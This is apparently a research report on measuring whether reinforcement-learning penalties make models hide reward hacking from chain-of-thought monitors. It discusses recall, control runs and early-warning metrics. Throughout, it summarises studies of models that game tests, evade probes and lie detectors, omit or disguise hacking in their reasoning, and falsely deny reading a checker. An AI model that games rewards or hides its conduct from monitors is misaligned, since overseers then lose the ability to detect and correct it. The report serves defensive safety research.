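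In every run with a probe penalty, hacks that the probe had always missed spread first, and the model's internals changed only after hacking had become dominant. Evaluating only the final checkpoint would not have revealed this order. The model wrote no chain of thought, so the order may differ for written reasoning, but the result is a reason to keep early checkpoints and to expect hacks that the monitor already misses to spread first.

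A model can also exploit gaps in a detector whose average performance looks adequate. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used a lie detector to help label training data, with a reward of 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for a truthful answer and −1 for a detected lie. If the detector caught a third of lies at random, lying would earn the same average reward as telling the truth, but a model can earn more by favouring lies the detector misses. Some of their reinforcement learning runs produced models that evaded the detector and deceived in over 85% of responses, while others, where the detector's recall was high enough, produced honest models.

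If quiet hacks replace overt ones on the same tasks, the change counts as obfuscation under the definition used here, because the behaviour has continued without the reasoning that used to accompany it. This is true even if every quiet hack resembles one the model could already produce.

### Comparing with a run without the penalty

The undetected hack rate, u, can also rise for reasons unrelated to the penalty. If hacking spreads from 40% to 60% of attempts while recall stays at 82%, u rises from 7.2% to 10.8%. Recall can also fall without a penalty. *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* is one of several works to report that models trained with reinforcement learning can hack without revealing it in their reasoning.

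A team therefore needs a control run from the same checkpoint, on the same tasks and for the same number of steps. The monitor also scores every attempt in the control, but its score does not affect the reward. Suppose the control ends with u at the 10.8% just calculated, while the penalised run ends like the last row of the table, with u at 16.8%. The penalised model hacks less often than the control, 24% against 60%, but it produces more hacks that the monitor misses.

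Falling recall together with a u above the unpenalised control is stronger evidence of obfuscation than falling recall alone, because neither the removal of overt hacks by itself nor a general spread of hacking that would have happened anyway can raise u above the control. Comparing the two runs also cancels some measurement errors, such as those from a labeller that errs equally often in both, but it doesn't cancel errors that depend on the hack rate.

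A u below the control's does not rule out obfuscation. If the penalised model hacked on 8% of attempts and the monitor missed every hack, recall would be zero, but u would be 8%, still below the control's 10.8%. The rate of quiet hacks is again more informative. If it exceeds the control's, the penalty has probably made quiet hacks more common, even if it has also prevented enough overt hacks to lower the total.

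One run of each kind is not enough, because results can vary widely with the random seed, as Zhou and Tao's did. Wong and colleagues ran each experiment with ten seeds. A team that cannot run several full controls can branch several short ones from the checkpoint where the penalty begins.

### Hacks that the monitor does not know

A penalised run can have more undetected hacks than its control without any hidden reasoning if the model has switched to a hack that the monitor does not recognise. Suppose the monitor's instructions warn about edited tests, but the model writes plainly that it will return an object that compares as equal to anything, and the monitor does not flag it. The penalty may well have caused the switch, but a reader who understands the hack can still see the plan in the text.

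Wong and colleagues found that a monitor can transfer poorly to hacks that emerge during training. A model writing short biographies learned to get reward for detail by inventing facts. A probe that caught 68% of the bad examples in its own training data caught only about 30% of the hacks that emerged.

To check whether the monitor is missing plans that the chain of thought still states, the team can give the chains of thought from the missed hacks to an informed reader, either a person who knows what the hack was or a language model with an updated description of it, and ask whether each one states the plan. Because a reader who expects to find a plan may see one in innocent text, the team should mix in honest attempts at the same tasks and ask the same question about them. If the reader finds the plan in most of the missed hacks and rarely in the honest attempts, the monitor needs better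 instructions. If the reader can't find it in the missed hacks either, the text no longer contains it in a recognisable form.

If the monitor misses the same share of this kind of hack in the control run as in the penalized run, the misses are due to the kind of hack rather than to any effect of the penalty on the reasoning.

A second monitor that has no information about the new hack is a weaker check. Wong and colleagues took three runs in which the accuracy of the judge used for the penalty had dropped by 43%, and tested three other language models that had played no part in training. Their accuracy dropped by 30% to 34%. All of these judges could see the code that overwrote the tests, but they misread it in similar ways. So a fresh monitor that catches the missed hacks shows that the text still contains the information, but one that misses them may just have the same weakness as the first.

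### Shorter or emptier reasoning

Longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor, according to *Monitoring Monitorability*, so anything that shortens them, such as a length penalty added to reduce computing costs, could lower recall. Anwar and colleagues list such compression and optimisation against a monitor as separate ways that training can damage monitorability.

Comparing hacks with honest attempts can distinguish general shortening from selective omission, because honest attempts have no hack to leave out. Suppose the average chain of thought behind a hack falls from 600 words to 300. If honest attempts at similar tasks also have their chains of thought fall to about 300 words, the model is writing less about everything. If they stay near 600, the shortening is specific to hacks, and a general length penalty doesn't explain it.

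Comparing recall only among chains of thought of similar length makes sense when something other than the monitor penalty shortened them. But the penalty can itself shorten the reasoning behind hacks, since less text gives the monitor less to flag. Adjusting for length would then remove part of the effect the team is trying to measure, so the comparison with honest attempts should come first.

MacDermott, Wei and colleagues trained a reasoning model under different incentives and measured monitorability by whether a monitor could predict a key hidden variable from the model's reasoning. After controlling for accuracy, they found no evidence that length penalties had consistent effects on monitorability. The same was true of KL regularisation, a standard reward term that discourages a model from drifting far from its starting point. Adversarial optimisation, which penalises the model when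 the monitor predicts correctly, did degrade the monitor's performance. Rewarding the model directly for being easy to monitor did not reliably help.

These results make it risky to blame a fall in recall on a length penalty just because the two coincided. They are compatible with Cundy and Gleave's finding that strong KL regularisation led to honest models instead of evasive ones, though the two may seem to conflict. Keeping a model near its starting point may do little for monitorability in ordinary training but matter a good deal when another part of the reward favours evasion.

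Reasoning can also become emptier because the model no longer needs it. A model that has used one shortcut thousands of times may produce it without working anything out in words, in which case there is no hidden plan to recover. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) distinguishes explicit hacking, which an observer can see in the output or chain of thought, from implicit hacking, where plausible but fabricated reasoning masks the exploit. An empty chain of thought fits neither description well, but a monitor will still miss the hack.

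The team can test for this by making the model answer without a chain of thought. If it hacks about as often, the hack doesn't depend on written reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict version of the test on multiple-choice problems. It counts the chain of thought as necessary only if the model gives the answer in question less than 1% of the time without one.

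Passing that test does not guarantee an informative chain of thought. On a difficult medical diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers for which reasoning was necessary, and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The written reasoning almost never mentioned either influence. As Bürger and colleagues explain, a model may need written steps for one part of a task, such as converting laboratory values into familiar units, and account for the patient's age separately in a single pass of internal computation. Similarly, a coding model might need to write out where the tests are and how they run, but decide to overwrite them without writing that down.

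### A changed monitor or threshold

The easiest explanation to check is that the monitor changed. A provider may update the underlying model, or somebody may edit the prompt or raise the threshold to reduce false alarms. This can be tested by running the current monitor on labelled hacks saved from before the penalty. If the monitor originally flagged 164 of 200 and now flags 120, its recall on the same text has fallen from 82% to 60%. Random variation in a language model's outputs could explain a difference of a few flags, but not 44, so the monitor must have changed.

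Recall can also fall because a team changed its judge, even if the change looks like an improvement. Wong and colleagues let two of their judges reason before giving a verdict. Qwen3 235B became more accurate at the end of training, while GLM 5.1 became less accurate. With reasoning switched on, GLM 5.1 also seemed more susceptible to code comments that justified the overwritten tests. A team that switched on its judge's reasoning halfway through a run might wrongly attribute the resulting fall in recall to the model being trained.

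If the monitor did change, the team should rescore the saved attempts from every checkpoint with one monitor version and one threshold. It also has to use the same evaluation tasks for every checkpoint, since *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that monitorability is related to the difficulty of the tasks used to measure it.

All these checks start from a visible fall in recall, but an overall score can stay level while one kind of reasoning disappears. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes a hypothetical model that mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected attempts and gets a lower reward only in those. The model could learn to stop mentioning such goals while a general monitorability score stayed constant. For reward hacking, a practical way to catch this is to report recall for each kind of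 hack, including rare ones, as well as the average.

### When rewards conflict

Whether hidden reasoning is a likely explanation also depends on what the training rewarded. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed a framework for predicting, before training starts, whether hidden reasoning is likely. They divide the reward into an output reward, which depends only on the final output, and a chain-of-thought reward, which depends only on the reasoning text. The chain-of-thought reward shapes which words the model writes. The output reward shapes the computation the model does while writing them, because that computation has to lead to a good final output. The framework assumes that a model's reasoning starts out transparent and that the model strongly tends to keep it that way.

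What matters is whether any text can satisfy both rewards and still describe the computation accurately.

- The rewards are in conflict if text that scores well cannot describe the computation that a good output requires. A penalty for talk of cheating has this effect when the model gets its output reward by cheating.
- They are orthogonal if some text does both. Under a rule that all reasoning must be in capital letters, a model can still announce its plan to hack the tests, in capitals.
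- They are aligned if writing high-scoring text makes the model carry out computation that improves the output, as when a grader rewards logically sound steps.

The prediction is that monitorability falls when the rewards conflict and otherwise stays high or improves. The researchers tested this in two settings, using both ordinary reinforcement learning and a version in which the model learns from feedback in its prompt. In the first setting, the model inserted a backdoor into code, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the backdoor. In the second, the model had to track a series of coin flips, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the coin. Monitorability collapsed under conflicting rewards and stayed high under orthogonal and aligned ones.

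One of the conflicting rewards in the coin task was a length penalty, which led the model to use abbreviations that no longer showed unambiguously what it was reasoning about. This may help explain why MacDermott and colleagues found no consistent effect of length penalties. A wordy model under a mild penalty still has room for a readable account of its reasoning, but a severe penalty on a task with many steps may not leave enough.

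The DeepMind researchers also found conflicting rewards much harder to optimise than the others, which they attribute to the tendency towards transparency. They suggest this is one reason some earlier experiments found no obfuscation even though the rewards favoured it. So if recall doesn't fall in a short or gentle run, that is only weak evidence that it won't fall in a longer or harsher one.

The framework is most useful for deciding which explanation of a gap to check first. If the only reward on the reasoning is a formatting rule, hidden reasoning is less likely, and a team should start with the monitor and the mix of hacks. If training penalizes the model for mentioning a hack but still rewards the hack itself, hidden reasoning is a serious possibility from the start.

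The conflict can also vary between tasks in one run. An accurate account of the model's solution earns both rewards if the model solved the problem honestly, but no accurate account can earn both if the model can pass only by hacking. If the penalty is causing the model to hide its reasoning, recall should fall further on problems that the model cannot solve. There is no obvious reason for a stricter threshold to affect mainly those problems. Nobody seems to have tested this inference directly. Hard problems can also be harder to monitor anyway, so the team would have to compare the size of the fall with the control's.

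### Pressure on outputs alone

The DeepMind framework is about rewards on the reasoning text, but never scoring that text may not be enough to prevent obfuscation. In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT*, Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025) penalised only what the model wrote outside its chain of thought, and the reasoning still changed. They call this effect feedback spillover.

Training a model to produce safe-looking outputs may also make its chain of thought look safe, in two ways. First, the training may generalise to everything the model writes, including its reasoning, because the same parameters produce both. Second, the output follows from the chain of thought, so a safe-looking chain of thought may make a safe-looking output more likely, and training would then reinforce both.

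Drori and colleagues have the evidence needed to call the result obfuscation in two of their three tasks. In one, Qwen3-8B worked at a command line and had to submit an answer to a checking script. The answer was random, so the model could succeed reliably only by reading it in the script. The researchers penalised outputs that contained the word "verifier" or, in other runs, outputs that a language-model judge flagged as discussing reading the script. The model still submitted the right answer nearly every time, but its chain of thought mentioned reading the script less often. In the other task, Qwen3-4B answered questions whose correct answers were also random and appeared only in a hint. With the penalty, the model still used the hint but mentioned it much less in its reasoning. All results are averages over ten runs.

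In both tasks a correct answer is good evidence of the behaviour, whatever the chain of thought contains. The remaining task had no such evidence. Qwen-14B factored the derivative of a polynomial and was penalised when the fully expanded derivative appeared in its output. The expanded form then disappeared from its reasoning as well. A reader pointed out that writing the expanded derivative was itself the penalised behaviour, so the behaviour had stopped and the monitor had missed nothing. One author agreed that this was not obfuscation. The example shows that, without a separate measure of the behaviour, a sound experiment on changes in reasoning can easily be misread as evidence of hiding.

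When a monitor searches for a phrase, its recall can also fall because the model merely changed its wording. In *Optimizing the Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, an earlier note from the same project, the penalised phrase was "ground truth". It almost disappeared from the reasoning while the model continued to read the answer from a variable of that name. A model that wrote "the stored answer" instead would evade the search without hiding anything from a human reader. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with a language model as judge, and the reasoning still contained less discussion of reading the script.

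Those runs passed 11 percentage points fewer tasks than runs without a penalty. Hiding the behaviour may lower the pass rate, but this effect may fade with longer training. One researcher later trained a run for 40,000 episodes instead of 10,000, and it passed 87% of tasks, above the 82.6% average of the shorter runs, with few mentions of the script left in its reasoning.

These are small models in artificial tasks, and *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT* notes that the models didn't need to write down the reasoning they left out. Frontier training may differ, but the results still affect the choice of control. The control run should penalise neither the chain of thought nor outputs that mention the hack. If it penalises those outputs, the control and the run with a chain-of-thought penalty may both lose the same information from their reasoning, which would make the gap between them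 small and falsely reassuring.

### Whether obfuscation implies intent

There is a case for using "obfuscate" only when a model deliberately hides its intent. In ordinary English the word usually suggests doing it on purpose, although people can also be obscure by accident. OpenAI interpreted its experiment as showing that the agent had learned to hide its intent. Developers worry most about a model that knows it is cheating and conceals it, since it might conceal other things too. If the term also covered a learned habit of saying less, a modest finding could sound like evidence of deliberate concealment.

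None of the measurements described so far can show whether the model is hiding its hacks on purpose. If training penalizes hacks that the model mentions in its reasoning but misses silent ones, silent hacks become more common. This can happen without the model representing the monitor or wanting to mislead it. A u above the control's is good evidence that the penalty produced extra undetected hacks, but it doesn't show that the model meant to conceal them, because deliberate concealment and an unintended drift into silence would produce the same rates.

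This report defines obfuscation by what changed in the text and what continued in the behaviour. Cundy and Gleave similarly call a response "deceptive" when the earlier conversation directly contradicts it. Drori and colleagues use "obfuscated" both for leaving out steps that the model did not need to write and for claiming to have used one method when it clearly used another. Someone reporting a gap should say which of these the transcripts contain, since a false claim is harder to dismiss as a habit of brevity than an omission is.

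*Optimizing the Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports that in most attempts under the judge penalty, the model falsely claimed in its output that it could not read the checking script, even though it read the script in the same turn. The researchers did not see this in runs without the penalty. Even so, the false claim may simply be one that the judge rewarded.

Another kind of evidence is whether the model can still identify its exploits as hacks. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) tested this in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B after reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Under prompts that discouraged or prohibited hacking, the trained models had often hidden or disguised it in their reasoning. The model still identified the exploits as reward hacks, but it described its own use of them as preventing reward hacking. This rules out lost knowledge as the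 explanation. The model may have been misleading its reader, or it may have learned a rationalisation that it applied to itself.

A team also cannot settle the matter with one suspicious transcript. Bürger and colleagues explain why, using experiments that add or remove a piece of information in the prompt. Suppose that a model gives a certain answer 50% of the time with a hint and 40% without it. The hint must then have influenced at least a fifth of the cases where the model gave that answer with the hint, (50 − 40)/50, but the experiment cannot identify which ones. If the chain of thought mentions the hint in only 2% of those cases, it often omits the hint's influence, yet any particular answer might have been the same without the hint. Similarly, comparing a penalised run with its control can show that the penalty made silent hacks more common, but not that it made a particular hack silent.

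A more direct test of intent would give the same checkpoint the same tasks under two prompts, one stating that a monitor reads the chain of thought and the other that nobody does. If the chain of thought omits plans to hack equally often under both, a fixed habit is the simpler explanation. If the plans reappear under the second prompt, the omission depends on the stated audience, which is closer to what people mean by hiding. The test would still not be conclusive, because the model might not believe the prompt, and because training could instil a habit of writing less whenever a prompt mentions a monitor.

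## How early in training the gap appears

An early audit may find the gap between hacking and what the monitor catches if that gap widens gradually, but not if it opens suddenly late in the run. To learn which happens, researchers have to record both the hacks and the monitor's verdicts throughout a run. Two 2026 studies did this with small models.

### Three environments under a monitor penalty

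In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen models in three environments, each with a flaw in its scoring.

- MBPP is a set of short Python problems. The model gets the reward for passing two visible tests, and a third, hidden test identifies the hacks. These runs lasted 1,500 steps.
- BigMath consists of hard maths problems. The answer checker accepts the correct answer, but also any negative number. These runs lasted 2,000 steps.
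- In Lean4, the model translates a mathematical statement into Lean 4, a language for formal proofs. It gets the reward if the translation compiles, so an empty statement earns as much as a faithful one. A language model judges which translations are hacks. These runs lasted 1,000 steps.

The monitor was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which read the problem and the chain of thought but not the output. On MBPP, an attempt earned 1 point for passing the visible tests, then gained 1 point if the monitor did not flag it or lost 1 if it did. A successful hack therefore earned 2 points if unflagged, the same as an unflagged honest success, and 0 if flagged, less than the 1 point for an unflagged honest failure.

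With this penalty, the MBPP model hacked less for about the first 400 steps, roughly a quarter of the run. It then returned to hacking, and the monitor now failed to detect the hacking from the model's chains of thought. When Anwar and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the monitor instead, the penalty again delayed the hacking without preventing it.

They describe no such dip on BigMath or Lean4. Hacking rose more slowly with the penalty than without it, but still became dominant. The monitor's accuracy also fell sharply in runs without the penalty, but the penalty made it fall faster and further.

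The model didn't have to discover the hack. Before the MBPP runs, the researchers fine-tuned it on solutions that passed only the visible tests, and in the BigMath prompt they told it that negative numbers would earn higher rewards. The 400 steps are therefore the time it took a familiar hack to come back in a form the monitor missed. A model that first had to find the hack might take much longer.

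The published curves are also smoothed, with a factor of 0.08. If that is the weight given to each new point, and the points are about ten steps apart as in the study's correlation analysis, the curves lag the raw data by about 115 steps on average. The lag is the same for hacking and accuracy, so it doesn't change which came first, but the return to hacking may have started well before it shows in the plot.

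### Why accuracy can fall when recall does not

The plots show the monitor's accuracy, which is the share of all its verdicts that are correct. Accuracy combines recall with the monitor's performance on honest attempts:

accuracy = hr + (1 − h)(1 − f)

A monitor's accuracy mostly reflects its false-positive rate when hacks are rare, and is close to its recall when nearly every attempt is a hack. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a monitor always catches 20% of hacks and wrongly flags 5% of honest attempts. If 5% of attempts are hacks, its accuracy is 91%. If hacking then spreads to 95% of attempts, its accuracy drops to 24%, even though its recall and false-positive rate haven't changed and the model has hidden nothing.

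This matters for the runs without a penalty, because hacking spread in those runs from a few attempts to most of them. Anwar and colleagues repeated the Lean4 experiment with another model, Gemma-4-12B-IT, and give averages for the start and end of training. With no penalty, hacking rose from 5.6% to 83.2% of attempts while the monitor's accuracy fell from 73.5% to 17.1%. A constant recall of about 5% with a constant false-positive rate of about 22% would produce both accuracies. In that case, the monitor would have missed nearly all of these hacks from the start, and its recall would not have fallen. Recall may well have fallen, but the accuracy figures can't establish it.

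At the end of a run, though, the hack rate h is so high that accuracy limits recall to a narrow range. Whatever the false-positive rate, recall must lie between (accuracy − (1 − h))/h and accuracy/h. The table below applies these bounds to the final averages for the Qwen models. The last two columns are calculated here and do not appear in the study.

| Environment | Monitor penalty | h | Accuracy | Possible recall r | Possible undetected hack rate u |
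|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | no | 95.7% | 92.5% | 92–97% | 3–8% |
| MBPP | yes | 72.0% | 28.5% | 1–40% | 44–72% |
| BigMath | no | 99.1% | 31.9% | 31–32% | 67–68% |
| BigMath | yes | 96.9% | 6.4% | 3–7% | 90–94% |
| Lean4 | no | 85.1% | 16.0% | 1–19% | 69–84% |
| Lean4 | yes | 98.4% | 0.8% | 0–1% | 98% |

In all three environments, the penalised runs ended with more undetected hacks than the runs without a penalty, even at the most favourable end of each range. The difference is largest on MBPP, where recall was at most 40% with the penalty and at least 92% without it. The 92% is less impressive than it looks, since a monitor that flagged every attempt would have been right 95.7% of the time. The Lean4 figures are the least reliable, because they depend on a language model's labels and the table of final results covers two seeds, although the plot's caption gives three.

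BigMath shows that a monitor can miss two thirds of hacks even when training includes no penalty. Anwar and colleagues call this obfuscation too. In sample outputs, they found chains of thought that read like real attempts, with correct intermediate steps, followed by an answer that exploited the checker. Under this report's definition, that is obfuscation only if training removed or disguised reasoning that used to be there. A model whose prompt recommends negative answers can add a minus sign without planning to, so its chain of thought may never have contained a plan. Chains of thought from hacks at early checkpoints would show whether it did.

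The monitor's accuracy is least informative about its recall early in a run, when hacks are rare and a warning would be most useful. A team that wants to find out when the gap appears has to plot h and r separately.

### Mutual information as an early warning

Measuring recall requires labelled hacks. Anwar and colleagues also tracked the mutual information between the chain of thought and the output, which doesn't require labels. It measures how much the chain of thought helps a reader predict the output, beyond what they could predict from the problem alone.

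They estimate it from groups of 16 attempts at the same problem. For an attempt with problem x, chain of thought z and output o, the estimate is

log π(o | z, x) − log [average of π(o | zₖ, x) over the 16 chains of thought zₖ]

Here π is the probability that the model itself assigns to the output. The first term uses the chain of thought that came before the output, and the second averages over all the chains of thought in the group. The researchers then divide the result by the length of the output.

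Suppose a small group has four chains of thought, and the model would give a certain output with probability 0.8 after its own chain of thought but only 0.2 after each of the other three. The average is 0.35, and the estimate is log(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83 before dividing by length. Now suppose the model would give the answer −3 with probability 0.8 after any of the four. The average is also 0.8, so the estimate is zero. In this case the reasoning doesn't affect the answer, and reading it gives a monitor no information about the answer.

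The same paper proves that reading the chain of thought can improve a monitor's accuracy by at most √(2I) over the best guess from the problem alone, where I is the information the chain of thought carries about whether the attempt is a hack. I can't exceed the mutual information between the chain of thought and the whole output, so a chain-of-thought monitor can't be useful when that mutual information is zero. A positive value doesn't guarantee a useful monitor, because the chain of thought may carry a lot of information about the output but none about whether it is a hack.

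Under the monitor penalty, the estimate and the monitor's accuracy moved closely together in two of the three environments.

| Environment | Spearman correlation | Average Pearson correlation within a moving window |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| BigMath | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Lean4 | −0.1 | 0.08 |

The Spearman correlation compares only the rank order of the values over the whole run. The windowed correlation measures whether the two quantities also move together within stretches of about 500 steps. On BigMath the windowed correlation is much weaker, so part of the high Spearman correlation reflects a shared downward trend.

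Neither correlation shows that mutual information falls first. Both compare the two curves at the same step, after smoothing and averaging over seeds, and Anwar and colleagues don't report a comparison with one curve shifted in time. Two curves that decline at every step have a Spearman correlation of exactly 1, even if most of the decline in one comes hundreds of steps before most of the decline in the other. Averaging over seeds also blurs the timing, since a fall at step 300 in one run and at step 600 in another becomes a single gentle slope.

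A proper test would use the unsmoothed values from each run separately. For each seed, the team would record the first checkpoint where the estimate had clearly dropped and the first where recall had, then count how often the estimate dropped first. The team would also need to count the runs where the estimate dropped but recall never did, because a measure that gives many false warnings isn't much use, even if it gives them early.

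The estimate may be responding to the spread of hacking as much as to any hiding. On MBPP, it ended at 0.002 in the runs without a penalty, 0.004 in the penalised runs and 0.015 in the runs trained on the correct reward. It was lowest in the runs without a penalty, even though the monitor still caught at least 92% of hacks in them. This is probably because a model that hacks on nearly every attempt produces much the same kind of program whatever it wrote beforehand.

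The mutual information estimate can also miss a monitor's failure. On Lean4, the Qwen model's estimate was 0.023 at the end of the penalised runs and 0.019 after training on the correct reward, but the monitor's accuracy was 0.8% after the penalised runs and 79% after training on the correct reward. With Gemma on the same task, the estimate fell from 0.027 to 0.003 under the penalty. On BigMath, the penalised runs ended with an estimate of −0.160. True mutual information cannot be negative, so only changes in the estimate mean much there.

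The estimate also depends on what the trained model can read, which may differ from what a monitor can read. In another environment with simple equations, the researchers rewarded a smaller model for both fooling the monitor and high mutual information. One of five runs developed reasoning that the monitor couldn't decode. That run had by far the highest estimate of all, although it solved few of the problems.

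### The order of evasion in ten-seed runs

The model in Wong and colleagues' study wrote no chain of thought, so the study offers only indirect evidence about hidden reasoning. It is still useful because they ran each set-up with ten seeds and did not fine-tune or prompt the model to hack. Each run in the coding environment lasted 400 steps, with 256 attempts per step.

In the probe-penalty runs, the activations changed only after hacking had become dominant. Both changes happened within the first 200 steps. A researcher who tested only the final checkpoint would find that the model's activations no longer trigger the probe, and might wrongly conclude that the disguise had made the hacking possible.

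If chains of thought follow the same order, a better monitor could still find the evidence for a time after recall first falls. No study has tested whether they do.

Even in these experiments, the order didn't always hold. One set of runs used a probe trained on examples of the hack itself. The probe suppressed hacking well, but on seeds that hadn't contributed to the probe's training data, the model's activations shifted about as much as in the runs with the ordinary probe. Evasion can therefore develop while the hack rate stays low, and a team that starts checking recall only after hacking has risen would miss it.

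With weak penalties, hacking emerged without evasion before or alongside it. Wong and colleagues conclude that the model tolerated light, infrequent penalties. Such a run has no quiet period, and its flag rate should rise with the hacking.

They also looked for changes before hacking began. In one example run, scores from a late-layer probe that was not used in the penalty rose at the start of training, then fell once activations at the penalised layer began to shift. The researchers suggest that the model may have been altering related activations before any hacking was visible. This result is worth following up, but a single run is not enough to justify an alarm.

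Across many runs, the team also calculated the size of the average monitor penalty relative to the rest of the reward during the first 20 steps, before hacking emerged. In runs with probes, a larger ratio went with more activation changes later, but the correlation had a magnitude of only 0.24. The ratio accounts for about 6% of the variation between runs, far too little to predict what any one run will do.

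### Whether other judges notice sooner

Researchers can look for an early warning by scoring the same attempts with judges that play no part in the penalty. Wong and colleagues compared the training judge with three held-out judges, as described earlier, but they also measured accuracy rather than recall, so some of the falls in accuracy could come simply from hacking becoming more common.

The study's benchmark results give an estimate of how much accuracy a judge could lose only because hacks became more common. Even if every attempt were a hack by the end of training, a judge with unchanged error rates would lose at most its original accuracy minus its original recall.

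| Judge | Accuracy before training | Recall before training | Largest loss from the spread of hacking alone | Reported fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B (used for the penalty) | 85.7% | 67.3% | 18 points | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 87.1% | 84.2% | 3 points | 34% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 92.3% | 87.1% | 5 points | 33% |
| GLM 5.1 | 85.2% | 67.0% | 18 points | 30% |

The spread of hacking explains very little for DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5, and the model's outputs had become harder for both to judge. The evidence is weaker for GLM 5.1, whose 95% interval runs from a 12% fall to a 48% fall.

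All these figures compare accuracy before and after training, so they don't show when each judge began to fail. Nobody yet knows whether a held-out judge gives an earlier warning than the training judge. Waiting for the judges to disagree would probably be a poor strategy, because the held-out judges lost most of the accuracy that the training judge lost. The reported falls differ by only 9 to 13 points, and even that difference is uncertain with three seeds.

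### What an early quiet period can show

In the charts in OpenAI's post, the penalised agent starts cheating later than the baseline agent, which resembles the delay on MBPP. The text doesn't say after how many epochs either agent starts, and with only one run of each kind, the delay could be due to the seed. The MBPP case also differs in that the model could hack from the beginning and temporarily did it less.

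During the quiet period in the MBPP runs, the model was in fact hacking less, according to a hidden test that was independent of the monitor. A team that audited its run at step 300 would have correctly concluded that the penalty was working, but it would have been wrong to expect the same at step 1,500.

When a monitor flags few hacks at a checkpoint, labels independent of the monitor can confirm that the model is not yet hacking much. But the fewer hacks there are, the harder it is to measure the monitor's recall, unless the team uses tasks with planted loopholes that the model still exploits.

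A low flag rate can also mean that the model has stopped solving the tasks. In 12 of Wong and colleagues' 670 training runs, the responses collapsed, mostly as a way of avoiding the monitor. In one of these runs, the monitor penalised the model steadily until about step 250, when the penalties and the correct answers both fell to almost zero. This would look like a great success on a chart of flags alone, but the rate of honest solutions shows the collapse.

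There is a simple reason why quiet periods can end abruptly. A kind of hack that the monitor misses may start out very rare. Each time it appears, it earns the full reward, and training makes it slightly more common. Assume, for illustration, that its odds double at a fixed interval. (Real training need not behave so regularly.)

| Initial share of undetected hacks | Steps per doubling | u passes 5% at step | u passes 50% at step | u at step 400 |
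|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 286 | 498 | 20% |
| 1% | 50 | 119 | 331 | 72% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 572 | 996 | 1.6% |

In the first row, u stays below 5% until step 286 and passes 50% about 200 steps later. The same process drives its growth from the start, but u is at first too low to see in a chart of the whole run. An audit could have revealed the missed hacks earlier, because u reaches 1% around step 167, and from then on a random sample of 300 unflagged attempts would have at least about a 95% chance of containing one.

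A run that doesn't hack early in training won't necessarily start later. When Wong and colleagues trained on an easier set of problems, 60% of the runs without a monitor hacked within 400 steps, compared with all of them on the hard set. They extended the runs on easy problems to 800 steps and saw only minor differences in hacking on their test problems. This is the best evidence that avoidance of hacking can last, though they didn't have the budget to extend the other runs.

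Running more seeds can show whether a quiet run is typical, but it takes many of them. On BigMath, Anwar and colleagues also tried a Llama monitor whose prompt described the exploit. Two of three penalised runs stayed mostly honest, while the third hacked on nearly every attempt and evaded the monitor. Zhou and Tao's runs split similarly between seeds. If three seeds all stay quiet, the chance that the next one won't could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. After ten quiet seeds, the limit is 26%.

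### Why step counts do not transfer

The 400 steps from MBPP can't serve as a general rule for when to audit most closely, because a step isn't a fixed amount of training. In Wong and colleagues' runs, each step used 256 new attempts, so 400 steps used about 102,000. In the Lean4 runs, the model produced 64 attempts at a time and trained on each batch four times. If each of the 1,000 steps is one such update, the whole run used about 16,000 attempts, less than a sixth as many despite having two and a half times as many steps. Epochs are no easier to compare, since their length depends on the number of tasks. One epoch was about 62 steps for Wong and colleagues, and OpenAI didn't give the length of its epochs in its post.

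Converting everything to attempts would not solve the problem, because the tasks and the monitor also affect the timing. Hacking began an average of 70 steps later on the easy problems than on the hard ones. Part of that delay may arise because Wong and colleagues count a run as hacking once hacks outnumber correct answers, and the model started with 49% correct on the easy problems and 20% on the hard ones. If hacks grew by a quarter of a percentage point per step on both sets and correct answers stayed level, hacks would outnumber correct answers at step 80 on the hard problems and step 196 on the easy ones.

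A stricter monitor can also delay the gap. In the equations environment, Anwar and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for solving problems while convincing the monitor that the model would fail. With the monitor's original instructions, the model learned to fool it almost completely. When they warned the monitor about missing steps, the model took much longer but eventually fooled it 90% of the time. If a pilot run had stopped at the point in training where the first monitor failed, the second would have looked safe.

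The same applies to a pilot with a smaller model or a shorter schedule. The three runs in the illustration above differ only in how common the missed hacks were at first and how fast they spread, yet their undetected hack rates at step 400 are 1.6%, 20% and 72%. A team can estimate both factors by repeatedly auditing its own run, but not from a step count taken from someone else's.

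## Setting alarm thresholds

An audit at each checkpoint gives the team a new estimate of the monitor's recall r. Some estimates will be low by chance, so before the penalty starts, the team needs to decide how low an estimate must be to trigger an alarm.

### Published rules

Nobody seems to have published an alarm rule for a monitor whose recall falls while hacking continues, and the closest advice includes no numerical threshold. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, suggest that developers might go back to an earlier checkpoint if monitorability degrades during training, but they say it is unclear how much monitorability is enough. The Frontier Model Forum, in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), asks developers to build standard monitorability tests and report the results. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought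 Monitorability* proposes four indicators for developers to disclose, including how well monitors detect misbehaviour, and finds that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind discloses all four.

OpenAI has released a set of tests for tracking monitorability over time. Its metric, g-mean², multiplies recall by the share of innocent attempts that the monitor leaves alone. It is a poor trigger for an alarm because a rise in that share can offset a fall in recall. If recall fell from 90% to 80% while the share of innocent attempts left alone rose from 80% to 90%, the product would stay at 72%.

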